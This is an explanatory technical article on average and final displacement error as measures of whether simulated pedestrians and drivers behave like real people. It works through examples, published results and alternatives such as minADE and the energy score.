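# Average and final displacement error as tests of whether simulated agents behave like people

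## What it means to check a simulator against recorded people

Average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) measure how far a predicted or simulated path is from a recorded one. ADE is the mean distance between the two over all time steps, and FDE is the distance at the last step. Both come from trajectory forecasting, where a program predicts the position of a pedestrian or car a few seconds ahead. Researchers who build traffic and crowd simulators have adopted both measures and often cite low values as evidence that their simulated people behave like real ones.

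A multi-agent traffic simulator moves many road users through a shared scene in small time steps, often a tenth of a second long. Each simulated pedestrian, cyclist or driver is an agent. Many of these simulators have no cameras or graphics. They represent agents as boxes on a map and output a trajectory for each one, which is a list of its positions at successive moments, usually in metres on the ground plane. A rollout is one run from a given starting situation.

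Developers of self-driving cars use simulators heavily. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) describe the first public contest for simulated traffic agents, run by the self-driving company Waymo. They give the usual reason for wanting such agents, which is that developers can test driving software cheaply and quickly in a simulator without putting a risky version on the road. Developers also use simulators to train driving software. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) took a program that had learned from human drivers in Boston and let copies of it drive among one another on simulated Singapore streets. The share of cars that reached their goals rose from 42% to over 90%, although the program never trained on a Singapore driver's path.

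Both uses need believable road users, and the two oldest ways of moving them are not very good. Log replay makes an agent repeat its recorded path whatever the others do, while hand-written rules move it by, for example, a formula for keeping a safe gap to the car in front. Montali and colleagues observe that replayed agents look far more aggressive than real drivers, because they never give way, while rule-based agents are too accommodating. Driving software will therefore look more dangerous than it is when tested against replayed agents, and probably safer than it is when tested against rule-based ones. Popular simulation platforms still typically rely on one or the other, according to a survey of the field, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026). The newer alternative is to learn the behaviour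 from recordings. The simplest form of this is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a model to copy the recorded person's next action.

### The recordings

To check simulated people against real ones, researchers use logged trajectories as the reference. A logged trajectory is the recorded path of a real person or vehicle.

The standard pedestrian recordings are the ETH and UCY datasets, a handful of scenes with names like "Hotel", "Zara" and "Students". The ETH part goes back to *You'll Never Walk Alone* (Pellegrini, Ess and colleagues, 2009), a paper on tracking people in bird's-eye video of busy places. Trackers at the time predicted each walker's path from that walker's own past movements. Pellegrini and colleagues objected that people have a destination, foresee collisions and adjust their path early to avoid them.

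*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a common choice for driving. The dataset holds more than 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from six US cities, over 570 hours in all, with ten measurements a second. It gives the position, size, heading and velocity of a box around every vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist in view, along with a map of lanes, crosswalks and signals. Benchmarks cut the scenes into windows of about nine seconds, give a model the first second as history, and require it to produce the other eight.

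The positions in these logs are estimates that detection and tracking software made from sensor data, with gaps where something blocked the view. The scenes are also not a random sample of driving. Ettinger and colleagues note that cars mostly go straight at a constant speed, so they searched a far larger body of driving for merges, unprotected turns, encounters between cars and pedestrians, and other eventful moments. A simulator's results on the Waymo data therefore show how well it does in such moments.

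### Forecasting, planning and simulation

The data suit more than one task, and the tasks are easy to confuse because in each one a program produces a sequence of future positions. Montali and colleagues distinguish the tasks by their output, how researchers evaluate it, and its purpose.

| Task | Output | Evaluation | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Future positions, headings and velocities of road users | Open-loop | Accurate motion that covers the different things each might do |
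| Planning | A path or control commands for the automated vehicle alone | Closed-loop | Safety, comfort, progress |
| Simulation | The whole scene, step after step, with all its agents | Closed-loop | Matching the distribution of real behaviour |

In open-loop evaluation, the model's output does not change what the model or anybody else meets next. The model is like a passenger who predicts, at every corner, where the car will be over the next few seconds, while the driver ignores the predictions. Even after a bad guess, the next one starts from the car's correct position. In closed-loop evaluation, each simulated step becomes the starting point of the next, so errors and reactions accumulate. The passenger now has the wheel. If they turn slightly late, the car ends up too far out, their next decision has to start from there, and an oncoming driver may brake.

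A forecaster can be useful without ever having to continue from its own errors. *MotionLM* (2023), which introduces a forecasting model, explains that an entry in the forecasting contest on the Waymo data gives six candidate trajectories for each target agent, with a probability for each trajectory. The simulation contest requires 32 eight-second rollouts of the entire scene, with up to 128 agents.

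Driving better than people is a success for a planner but, strictly, a failure for a simulated driver. Montali and colleagues encountered this problem in the 2023 entries, where several teams had added mechanisms to minimize collisions. Real traffic includes close calls and distracted drivers, so a simulation without them omits some of the situations that the software under test will face.

A forecasting measure came to be used to test simulators partly because simulator research borrows from forecasting. Every entrant in the 2023 contest built mainly on an existing forecasting model, and the borrowing began before then. Of the 13 earlier evaluation schemes that Montali and colleagues list, nine include ADE or its best-of-several variant. Montali and colleagues think ADE has "limited effectiveness", because people in a given situation usually have more than one realistic option.

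### What "behaves like a person" can mean

Behavioural fidelity is the degree to which simulated agents behave as people do in the same situations. The phrase covers at least three different claims.

- **Path:** the agent reproduces what this particular person did on this occasion.
- **Range:** over many rollouts, the agent does the various things that people do in this situation, about as often as they do them.
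- **Reaction:** the agent responds to others as people would, including when the others do something that is not in the recording.

Other researchers divide fidelity differently. In *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared language-model agents with 43 hours of recordings from a real office, and separated fidelity to individuals from fidelity to the population. They found that agreement at the population level can hide errors about individuals. Their individual level concerns a person's habits over days, which is less strict than requiring an agent to reproduce one path. For traffic, Rahmani and colleagues ask whether rollouts are realistic, whether agents react plausibly to each other, and whether they are safe and obey the rules. Safety and obedience to rules are fair requirements for a self-driving car but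 an odd test of human likeness, since people sometimes run red lights.

A single street scene can show how path, range and reaction differ. Ettinger and colleagues give an example from their data in which a car waits for a pedestrian to finish crossing at a crosswalk before starting its turn. Suppose a developer wants to simulate the driver.

With log replay, the car waits exactly as long as the recorded car did, so its displacement error is zero. But it waits that long in every rollout, so it doesn't reproduce the range of behavior at that corner, where some real drivers would creep forward early or turn ahead of the pedestrian. It also doesn't react to the pedestrian. If she stops halfway to pick up a glove in the simulation, the car still sets off on schedule and hits her.

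The developer could instead look up when a thousand drivers started their turns at similar corners and pick one of those times at random for each rollout. Over many rollouts, the spread of starting times will match the drivers', so the simulator will pass a check of range that covers only the cars. But the chosen time doesn't depend on where the pedestrian is, so some rollouts will still end in a collision. Most will also miss the logged starting time by a second or two, which soon puts the turning car several metres from its logged position.

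A third design keeps the car still until the crosswalk is empty. It responds to the glove as a careful driver would, but it never turns first, so its range of behavior is too narrow. Its position error is large wherever the recorded driver did turn first, even though nobody watching the simulation would find the car's behavior strange.

Displacement error measured for one agent alone can also miss failures in the scene around it. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the example of a parked car whose position a model predicts with zero error, even though another simulated vehicle drives into it.

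Range and reaction partly overlap. If a simulator matched the full joint distribution of driver and pedestrian behavior, its cars would hit pedestrians no more often than real cars do, and to that extent it would be reacting properly. The reaction claim also covers situations that nobody recorded. Developers most want to explore these because the software under test will not drive exactly as the car in the log did. Rahmani and colleagues point out that recordings are mostly observational, and so do not settle how people would have reacted had the car done something else. Comparing a simulator with logs, whether by position or any other measure, therefore cannot fully test its reactions in unrecorded situations.

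### Displacement error in current work

Simulator papers from 2026 still report ADE, but under various names. *VectorWorld* (2026), a generative model of driving scenes, calls it "trajectory accuracy". *A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections* (2026) uses ADE and FDE as its main comparison of how well models do at "trajectory reconstruction", and counts events such as running a red light separately. These labels describe the arithmetic fairly, while some others imply more.

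In *Seeing Beyond the Next Step*, Hong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained a program to steer pedestrians through crowds, and they report ADE and FDE against held-out human paths as "motion fidelity". They call motion human-like if untrained observers prefer it to the alternatives and it also agrees with recorded trajectories on measurable axes, so displacement error is part of the evidence that motion is human-like. To test observers' preference, they had twenty people rate anonymised rollouts from four methods on a seven-point scale. The new method averaged 4.94, compared with 3.54 for the best of its rivals.

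Their results can be read as evidence both for and against ADE. In both scenes where they measured it, ADE ranks the four methods in the same order as the observers' average rating. This supports ADE, though four methods are a small sample and the two lowest ratings are nearly equal. However, CCP, an earlier crowd model with the second-lowest ADE in both scenes, was the worst of the four at getting its agents to their destinations without a collision. It succeeded for 33% of agents in the first scene and 28% in the second, compared with 72% and 66% for the new method. CCP even had the lowest FDE in the second scene.

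For drivers, Wang and colleagues argue that ADE changes meaning once the simulator runs closed-loop, and should then be read as "behavioral similarity rather than prediction accuracy". In a later appendix of the same paper, they write that it is not a good metric for closed-loop evaluation, because they never aimed to copy the expert's path exactly. The second remark seems sounder. A simulated car scores well on ADE if it stays near the recorded car, but they wanted cars that drive the way people in Singapore drive. To test for that, they relied mainly on the Waymo challenge's realism score, which compares distributions.

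## How the two errors are computed and what moves them

Take an agent with logged positions $p_1, \dots, p_T$ and simulated positions $\hat p_1, \dots, \hat p_T$ at the same $T$ moments. Its two errors are

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat p_t - p_t\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{FDE} = \lVert \hat p_T - p_T\rVert,$$

where the double bars stand for straight-line distance. For a whole dataset, researchers average both over all the agents, as in the formulas of *Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Using Dynamics-based Deep Learning* (2023). The formulas compare each simulated position only with the logged position at the same moment, so an agent in the right place at the wrong time has an error just like an agent in the wrong place.

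ADE and FDE became standard in pedestrian forecasting after Alahi, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *Social LSTM*, used them to test a neural network that predicts each person's path partly from how people nearby are moving. They credit ADE to the 2009 tracking paper by Pellegrini and colleagues but name no source for FDE. Their test is still the usual one for the ETH and UCY recordings. A model is given 3.2 seconds of a pedestrian's path and predicts the next 4.8. Positions are 0.4 seconds apart, so it receives 8 and predicts 12. The model is trained on four of the five scenes and tested on the fifth.

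Even in that 2016 comparison, ADE and FDE ranked two of the models differently. Social LSTM had a much lower ADE (0.27 m against 0.39 m) but a slightly higher FDE (0.61 m against 0.60 m) than the social force model, an older hand-written model in which pedestrians attract and repel one another.

Papers differ on whether ADE squares the distances. Alahi and colleagues call it a "mean square error", and *Joint Metrics Matter* (Weng, Hoshino and colleagues, 2023) prints it with a squared distance. Taken literally, this would be a different measure, in square metres, in which one miss of 2 m counts as much as four misses of 1 m. It is probably just loose notation, because *Joint Metrics Matter* reports an ADE of 0.233 and an FDE of 0.393 for the forecasting model AgentFormer, and *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving* (Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp,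 2023), which describes ADE as an average of plain distances, gives the same two values in metres.

### One pedestrian, five faults

Suppose the logged pedestrian walks in a straight line at 1.4 m/s. She covers 0.56 m in each 0.4-second time step and 6.72 m in the full 4.8 seconds. A simulated pedestrian who starts beside her but walks 10% too slowly falls a further 0.056 m behind at each time step. The average displacement error over the 12 time steps is 6.5 × 0.056 = 0.36 m, and the final displacement error is 12 × 0.056 = 0.67 m.

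Another simulated pedestrian follows the right path at the right speed, but one second late. Once both are walking, he is 1.4 m behind her at every step, so his ADE and FDE are both 1.4 m. A pedestrian who keeps level with her but walks half a metre to one side has an ADE and FDE of 0.5 m.

To see what kind of error each of them makes, split the gap into a part along the logged path and a part across it. If $u_t$ is a vector of length one in the direction in which the logged person is walking, and $n_t$ is the same vector turned by 90 degrees, then

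$$a_t = (\hat p_t - p_t)\cdot u_t, \qquad c_t = (\hat p_t - p_t)\cdot n_t, \qquad \lVert \hat p_t - p_t\rVert = \sqrt{a_t^2 + c_t^2}.$$

The along-path part $a_t$ is negative when someone is behind and positive when they are ahead. The sign of $c_t$ depends on which side of the path they are on. Squaring removes both signs, and adding the squares combines the two parts, so nobody can recover them from the distance.

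| Simulated pedestrian | ADE | FDE | Along-path error at the end | Across-path error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% too slow | 0.36 m | 0.67 m | 0.67 m behind | 0 |
| 10% too fast | 0.36 m | 0.67 m | 0.67 m ahead | 0 |
| Right speed, heading 5.7° off | 0.36 m | 0.67 m | 0.03 m behind | 0.67 m |
| Right path, one second late | 1.40 m | 1.40 m | 1.40 m behind | 0 |
| Right speed, 0.5 m to one side | 0.50 m | 0.50 m | 0 | 0.50 m |

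The slow walker, the fast walker and the one who veers off are all the same distance from the logged pedestrian at every step, so no formula that uses only those distances can distinguish them, even though a developer would want to fix each one differently.

The ratio of FDE to ADE gives a little information about how the error grows, but none about its direction. It is 1 for a constant offset, about 1.85 for a gap that grows steadily over 12 steps, and higher if the growth accelerates.

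The order of the scores is also strange. The latecomer has by far the worst score, although someone watching only the simulation would see nothing wrong with him. The pedestrian half a metre to one side scores far better, even if that puts her in the road.

Reporting $a_t$ and $c_t$ separately needs no extra data, because computing ADE already requires the positions. It distinguishes a walker who veers from one who is slow, and the signs distinguish slow walkers from fast ones. It still misses many differences, such as a walking speed that oscillates around the right value and so never produces a large gap.

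### Measures that ignore timing

Some distances between paths are designed to ignore when the agent reached each point. The best known is the Fréchet distance. If a person walks one path and a dog walks the other, each free to slow down or stop but not to turn back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end. Dynamic time warping pairs sampled points from the two paths in order, can pair one point with several, and uses the pairing with the smallest total distance.

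Suppose a pedestrian walks 4.2 m across a cycle path and stops on the other side. The simulated pedestrian waits one second, then makes the same movement along the same line. Both reach the other side before the 4.8 seconds are over. The Fréchet distance between their paths is zero, and dynamic time warping leaves only the small gaps between sample points. FDE is also zero, because it depends only on where they end up. ADE is 0.86 m, so it is the only one of the four measures that clearly reflects the delay, which is long enough to determine whether a cyclist has to brake.

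Path-shape distances are therefore useful alongside ADE but poor replacements for it. A high ADE with a low Fréchet distance points to an error in timing. But path-shape distances still partly depend on timing when the recording stops after a fixed number of seconds. Both methods pair the last point of one path with the last point of the other, so the pedestrian who walks 10% too slowly still has a Fréchet distance of 0.67 m.

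### Horizon, speed, sampling and pooling

If an agent's speed is wrong by a constant amount $\Delta v$, the time horizon is $H$ seconds and the steps are $h$ seconds apart, then

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \Delta v\,\frac{H + h}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{FDE} = \Delta v\, H.$$

With $\Delta v$ = 0.14 m/s, this gives the slow walker's ADE of 0.36 m and FDE of 0.67 m. Over the eight seconds of the Waymo benchmarks, with ten positions a second, the same walker would have an ADE of 0.57 m and an FDE of 1.12 m. The pedestrian half a metre to one side would still have 0.5 m for both. A longer horizon therefore makes speed faults count for more relative to sideways ones, and can reverse the ranking of two simulators. According to *VectorWorld*, small violations of vehicle dynamics at each step barely affect short-horizon measures but accumulate over rollouts of a kilometre or more.

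Speed has an even larger effect. If a real car travels at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) and the simulated car drives 10% too slowly for eight seconds, the ADE is 5.7 m and the FDE is 11.2 m. These errors are ten times the walker's, although the driver's proportional error is no larger. An ADE averaged over cars and pedestrians therefore mostly reflects errors for the fast cars. Walking speeds also differ between places, which is why *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) sets its prediction horizon from an average speed estimated separately for each dataset.

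Stationary agents can lower or raise the average error. If half the agents in a recording are parked cars and the simulator leaves them where they are, their errors are zero, and the average is half what it would be for the moving agents alone. But some models raise the error by making stationary agents move. Uhlemann and colleagues tested five learned forecasters on the ETH and UCY scenes and found that all of them tended to predict that standing people would walk off in some direction. They name this as the most prominent cause of the differences in accuracy they observed.

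The sampling rate has little direct effect on the average. With ten positions a second instead of two and a half, the slow walker's ADE over 4.8 seconds drops from 0.36 m to 0.34 m. But the sampling rate can greatly affect the model's input. Suppose a program estimates a pedestrian's speed from her last two positions, and the tracker has misjudged the distance between them by 5 cm. If the positions are 0.4 seconds apart, the speed is off by 0.125 m/s and the prediction misses by 0.6 m after 4.8 seconds. If they are 0.1 seconds apart, it misses by 2.4 m. A researcher who changes the interval but keeps 12 steps also changes the horizon, and may not notice.

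Both errors also depend on how they are averaged. The error usually reported for ETH/UCY is the average of five scene averages, so each scene has the same weight however many people are in it. Weng and colleagues count 1.4 pedestrians per 20-step sequence in the ETH scene and 25.7 in the university scene. ETH is also the hardest scene for most models. In Weng and colleagues' results, it accounts for 39% of AgentFormer's total error across the five scenes, so a model that improved only on ETH would have a much lower average error.

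### Published values that do not match

So many things affect the two errors that values from different datasets are not comparable, even when both are in metres. Papers often use other units. For the Stanford Drone Dataset, another common set of pedestrian recordings, Weng and colleagues give AgentFormer's ADE as 8.01 pixels. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (2025) measures errors in squared pixels, over at most 1.5 seconds.

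Mismatches between papers that use the same dataset are more worrying. Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), in *STEP*, warn that papers differ in which parts of a dataset they count, and that slight differences of this kind can greatly change the results. Researchers also differ in how they divide recordings into training and test data. Some hold out a whole location for testing, some hold out a share of the recordings from each location, and some split at random. The test is easier for a model trained on other recordings from the same street corner than for one trained only on other places. *STEP* is a software platform intended to remove these differences by training and testing all models under the same conditions.

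Weng and colleagues learned how much such details matter when they re-ran published models for a comparison. The original figures for Trajectron++, a widely cited forecaster, were wrong because of what they call a "data snooping bug", which gave the model information it should not have had. Uhlemann and colleagues mention known problems with how the code computed velocity and acceleration. That would be consistent with the bug, since a velocity computed from the positions before and after the present moment uses a future position that the model is supposed to predict.

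Another model, View Vertically, had used a different sampling rate for the ETH scene and a slightly different split of the Hotel scene. Weng and colleagues retrained both models. They also retrained a third, Y-Net, without the scene map its developers had given it, so that all models had the same input. Y-Net's results were worse than the published ones. Uhlemann and colleagues couldn't reproduce Y-Net's published results either, despite extensive tuning.

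Incorrect results can persist in later papers' comparison tables. For Trajectron++, tested on the same five scenes and scored on the best of 20 predictions, the corrected run gives an ADE of 0.316 m and an FDE of 0.548 m, while Uhlemann and colleagues got about 0.27 m and 0.49 m. *Learning Velocity and Acceleration* (2025) still lists 0.19 m and 0.41 m. The spread between these figures is larger than the improvements of a few centimetres that new methods often claim.

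### The constant-velocity walker

The best-known warning about displacement error comes from a test of a very simple model. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) assumed that each pedestrian would keep the direction and speed given by their last two observed positions. They compared this rule with neural networks on the five ETH and UCY scenes. Some of those networks produce 20 predictions and are scored on the closest, so Schöller and colleagues also made a version of the rule that draws 20 straight lines, each with a random change of direction (standard deviation 25 degrees).

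| Method | Predictions per person | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 | 0.39 m | 0.83 m |
| RED (neural network) | 1 | 0.44 m | 0.91 m |
| SR-LSTM (neural network) | 1 | 0.45 m | 0.94 m |
| Linear regression | 1 | 0.48 m | 0.97 m |
| Constant velocity, random directions | Best of 20 | 0.28 m | 0.56 m |
| Social GAN (neural network) | Best of 20 | 0.32 m | 0.60 m |
| SoPhie (neural network) | Best of 20 | 0.54 m | 1.15 m |

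The single-prediction result is more solid than the 20-prediction result. Among the methods with 20 predictions, Social GAN had the lower ADE in three of the five scenes, including the crowded university one. Its average across scenes was worse because it did badly in the ETH and Hotel scenes. Averaging over people instead of scenes would probably have put it first.

Schöller and colleagues found that part of the reason was a flaw in how people trained the networks. In the Hotel scene most people walk up and down the image, whereas in the other scenes most walk from side to side, so a network trained on those scenes learned to predict sideways motion. A simple network had an ADE of 1.59 m in the Hotel scene. This fell to 0.30 m when the network took relative instead of absolute positions as input and the training paths were randomly rotated.

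Cutting the networks' history from seven past movements to one made no real difference to their accuracy. Adding the past positions of each person's 12 nearest neighbours made it worse, with RED's ADE rising from 0.41 m to 0.45 m. Even adding the neighbours' true future positions, which no forecaster could have, did not lower ADE. Schöller and colleagues conclude that interactions are either too complex to predict or have little influence on most people's paths. The experiment does not show which is true, because a better network might have made use of the neighbours' future positions.

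A low ADE on these recordings can simply mean that the data are easy to predict. A constant-velocity walker has no destination and does not react to anyone, so two of them on crossing lines would walk through each other. It still had the lowest error of any method that made one prediction.

Uhlemann and colleagues point out that strictly linear walking makes up only a small part of the data, but that a straight line is often a reasonable approximation to the rest over 4.8 seconds. The constant-velocity results fit this. Their ratio of FDE to ADE is 2.1, above the 1.85 of a steady drift, so people did change speed or direction during the window, but not by enough to ruin the prediction. *Situation-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with Spatio-Temporal Attention Model* (2019) describes mostly straight paths with few interactions in the ETH scenes, people turning in at a shop entrance in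 the Zara scenes, and groups standing around in the university scenes.

Learned models have improved since 2019, at least with 20 predictions. AgentFormer's ADE of 0.233 m and FDE of 0.393 m are clearly better than those of the 20 straight lines, and the 2025 survey *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* lists 0.22 m and 0.32 m for a newer model. With a single prediction, constant velocity still did better in 2023 than all five learned models that Uhlemann and colleagues tested. It had an ADE of 0.52 m and an FDE of 1.141 m, while the closest model, Trajectron++, had 0.555 m and 1.162 m.

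Those constant-velocity figures are about a third higher than those Schöller and colleagues published for the same rule on the same five scenes. The rule has no training and no randomness, so the difference must come from how the two groups prepared the data or computed the errors. Schöller and colleagues included pedestrians who were in view for as little as 0.8 seconds of the prediction period, which may explain part of the difference because errors for those pedestrians have less time to grow. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from an ADE of 0.4 m alone, and researchers should at least report the constant-velocity rule's errors on exactly the same data.

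Forecasting methods still use straight-line predictions. *TrajEvo* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write and improve short forecasting programs, each of which makes 20 predictions per person. In one printed example, the straight-line continuation was the closest of the 20 in 67 cases, and no other prediction shown was closest in more than 10. The best programs also beat neural networks on recordings from a place that neither had trained on. The robot planner in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (August 2026) also assumes constant velocity for pedestrians on straight paths. That is sensible for a robot that can observe people again a moment later and correct its forecast, but a simulated pedestrian who followed the same rule would never step aside for the robot.

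## One recorded path, many possible ones

The constant-velocity walker has a low displacement error without behaving like a person. A simulator can also reproduce people's behaviour perfectly and still have a high error.

1. People in the same situation act differently.
2. The log holds only one of the things they might have done.
3. The distance to that one outcome counts every other outcome as an error, including those that are just as human.

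Nobody seriously disputes that a log records only one outcome. *The Garden of Forking Paths* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) calls this a fundamental problem of real-world trajectory datasets, including ETH and UCY. There is less evidence on how differently people act in the same situation, but the effect of that variation on displacement error follows from arithmetic.

### A pavement with a planter in the middle

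Suppose a large planter stands in the middle of a pavement. Half of all pedestrians pass 1 m to the left of its centre and half pass 1 m to the right, and there is no way to predict which side a person will choose. A faithful simulator sends each simulated pedestrian left or right with equal probability. An averaging simulator sends everyone along the average of the human paths, which runs straight through the planter. For simplicity, we compare only sideways positions at the moment of passing.

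The faithful simulator chooses the logged person's side half of the time, with an error of zero, and is 2 m off the other half. Its mean distance is 1 m and its mean squared error is (0 + 4)/2 = 2 m². The averaging simulator is always 1 m off, so its mean distance is also 1 m, but its mean squared error is 1 m². The averaging simulator therefore scores better on squared error, even though it walks everyone through a planter and the faithful simulator behaves exactly like people.

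That factor of two is general. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*, prove it for any simulator whose outcomes have a finite variance. Let $Y$ be what a person does and $X$ what the simulated agent does, each written as a list of numbers, such as all the positions in a trajectory. Let $\mu_Y$ and $\mu_X$ be their averages. The error splits into three parts:

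$$X - Y = (X-\mu_X) - (Y-\mu_Y) + (\mu_X-\mu_Y).$$

Squaring this gives three squared terms and three cross terms. The deviations from the averages are zero on average, and the simulator's random choice is independent of the logged person's, so the cross terms vanish on average. That leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert^2 = \lVert \mu_X-\mu_Y\rVert^2 + V_X + V_Y,$$

where $V_X$ and $V_Y$ are the total variances of the simulated and the human outcomes. A perfect simulator has the right average and the right variance, so its expected squared error is $2V_Y$. A simulator that always follows the average path has no variance of its own, so its expected squared error is only $V_Y$. Developers who tune a simulator to lower this error will therefore tend to remove its variation, even where people really do vary. More recordings don't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of the same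 misleading number.

ADE uses plain distances, so the result depends on how people's paths are distributed. In the planter example, where people split evenly between left and right, the two simulators tie at 1 m. A simulator that sends everyone left also scores 1 m, as does any mixture of left, right and middle. If 60% of people pass on the left instead, the faithful simulator's mean distance is 0.96 m, while sending everyone left gives 0.80 m. If people's positions follow a bell curve around the average path, the faithful simulator's ADE is $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.41, times that of the average path.

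A simulator that chooses randomly between paths can never have a lower expected ADE than the best of those paths, because its expected ADE is a weighted average of theirs.

*MOVEBENCH* (Kay, Bar and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasts of where an animal will be between an hour and a week later, using 2.6 million GPS positions from more than 800 animals of 110 species. When the researchers scored forecasts by expected distance to the recorded position, the best forecast was that the animal would not move at all. They explain that an animal may head for either of two places, and a point between them has a low expected distance even if the animal would never go there. A wild animal over a week is far less predictable than a pedestrian over five seconds, so the effect should usually be milder for pedestrians.

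### Keeping the closest of several rollouts

Researchers usually address this with minADE. They run the simulator several times from the same starting situation, compute the ADE of each rollout and keep the lowest. minFDE is the lowest FDE, found the same way.

In pedestrian forecasting, the practice of scoring only the closest of several predictions goes back largely to Gupta, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Social GAN*. They objected that networks trained to minimise distance learn "average behavior", and they wanted several good predictions instead. They trained a network to make 20 predictions for each person and counted only the closest one, both in the training loss and in testing.

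With one prediction per person and no special training, Gupta and colleagues' network had an ADE of 0.74 m over 4.8 seconds on the ETH and UCY scenes. A simple recurrent network that ignored other people had a lower error, 0.70 m. Gupta and colleagues explain that each of their network's predictions may be a plausible future other than the recorded one. Taking the closest of 20 predictions from their network lowered its error to 0.67 m, and also training it for variety lowered the error to 0.58 m. But the recurrent network was still scored on a single prediction, and for a fair comparison it would also have needed to produce varied predictions.

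minADE does repair something. Among 20 rollouts of the faithful planter simulator, at least one will almost certainly pass on the logged side, so its expected minimum error is practically zero. Sending everyone left, or everyone through the planter, still gives 1 m.

Taking the minimum error over $N$ rollouts fails when a simulator does the right things in the wrong proportions. Suppose real pedestrians pass on the left and right equally often, but 90% of simulated pedestrians pass on the left. The minimum error is 2 m if all $N$ rollouts miss the side the logged person took, and zero otherwise. All $N$ miss with probability $0.9^N$ if the person went right and $0.1^N$ if the person went left, so the expected minimum error is $0.9^N + 0.1^N$ metres.

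| Rollouts | Faithful simulator | 90% pass on the left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| 6 | 0.03 m | 0.53 m |
| 20 | 0.00 m | 0.12 m |
| 100 | 0.00 m | 0.00 m |

The biased simulator looks poor with six rollouts, good with 20 and perfect with 100, although its pedestrians behave the same way in every case. Absurd rollouts also add almost nothing to the minimum error. If half of the simulated pedestrians walk through the planter and a quarter pass on each side, the expected minimum error over 20 rollouts is 3 mm.

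In *Symphony*, Igl, Kim and colleagues (2022) encountered the same weakness with simulated cars at Waymo. They took a simulator trained by behavioural cloning and added a search that regularly discarded the least realistic-looking rollouts. On Waymo's own data, the share of scenes with a collision fell from 16.7% to 1.8%, but the simulated cars now turned right too rarely. Even so, the minimum error over 16 rollouts, computed for the whole scene, improved slightly, from 2.16 m to 2.07 m. This error can be low even if only one of the 16 rollouts includes the right turn. The problem did show up in a comparison of how sharply the roads chosen by simulated and real cars curved, where the measured difference almost doubled.

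*Probabilistic Symmetry for Multi-Agent Dynamics* (Sun, Walters and colleagues, 2022) shows a similar gap in forecasts of car trajectories. Two of the tested models had nearly the same minADE over six samples, 1.64 m and 1.74 m. Each model also predicted regions that should have contained the car's true position 90% of the time, but two seconds ahead, one model's regions contained it 8.5% of the time and the other's almost never. The minADE scores gave little indication that both models were badly overconfident.

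The number of samples also affects which simulator scores best. Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, prove that training on the closest of several predictions leads to approximately the square root of the true probability density. This flattens the distribution, making rare outcomes too common and a bell curve 1.41 times as wide as it should be.

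Zhou and colleagues calculated which spread gives the lowest expected minimum error for different numbers of runs. When the outcome is a single number that follows a bell curve, the best-scoring spread is 0.55 times the true spread for two runs, 0.95 times for five and 1.28 times for 20, and it levels off at 1.73 times as more runs are added. For a trajectory of 1,200 values, the best-scoring spread would level off negligibly above the true spread, but nobody could simulate enough runs to reach that point, and between 10 and 2,000 runs it more than doubles. A contest with a fixed number of runs is consistent, but it favours simulators whose spread happens to suit that number.

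### Scoring all the rollouts together

The score should be lowest, on average, for a simulator that behaves as people do. Statisticians call a score proper if no wrong distribution can beat the true one on average, and strictly proper if every wrong distribution does worse. The squared error of a single rollout isn't proper, because a simulator that always produces the average path has a lower average error than one that varies its paths as people do.

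The energy score is strictly proper, provided that distances have a finite average. For a simulator that produces outcomes $X$ and a logged outcome $y$, it is

$$\mathrm{ES} = \mathbb{E}\lVert X-y\rVert - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are two independent rollouts, and lower is better. The first term is the mean distance to the log. The other subtracts half the mean distance between rollouts, so variation lowers the score as long as it doesn't take the rollouts too far from what people do.

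At the planter, two rollouts of the faithful simulator are equally likely to be 0 m or 2 m apart, so the average distance between them is 1 m. The energy score subtracts half of that distance, which gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The averaging simulator's rollouts are all the same, so nothing is subtracted and its score is 1.

| Simulated pedestrians | Mean squared error | Mean distance | Closest of 20 | Energy score |
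|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half left, half right (faithful) | 2.0 m² | 1 m | 0.00 m | 0.50 m |
| 90% left, 10% right | 2.0 m² | 1 m | 0.12 m | 0.82 m |
| All left | 2.0 m² | 1 m | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| All through the planter | 1.0 m² | 1 m | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| Half through the planter, a quarter on each side | 1.5 m² | 1 m | 0.00 m | 0.63 m |

These are averages over many pedestrians. For one person who went left, the simulator that sends everyone left has a perfect energy score of 0, while the faithful simulator has 0.5. The faithful simulator has the better average only because other people go right. Researchers can average over many different situations, even if each was recorded only once, and the true distributions will still have the lowest expected score.

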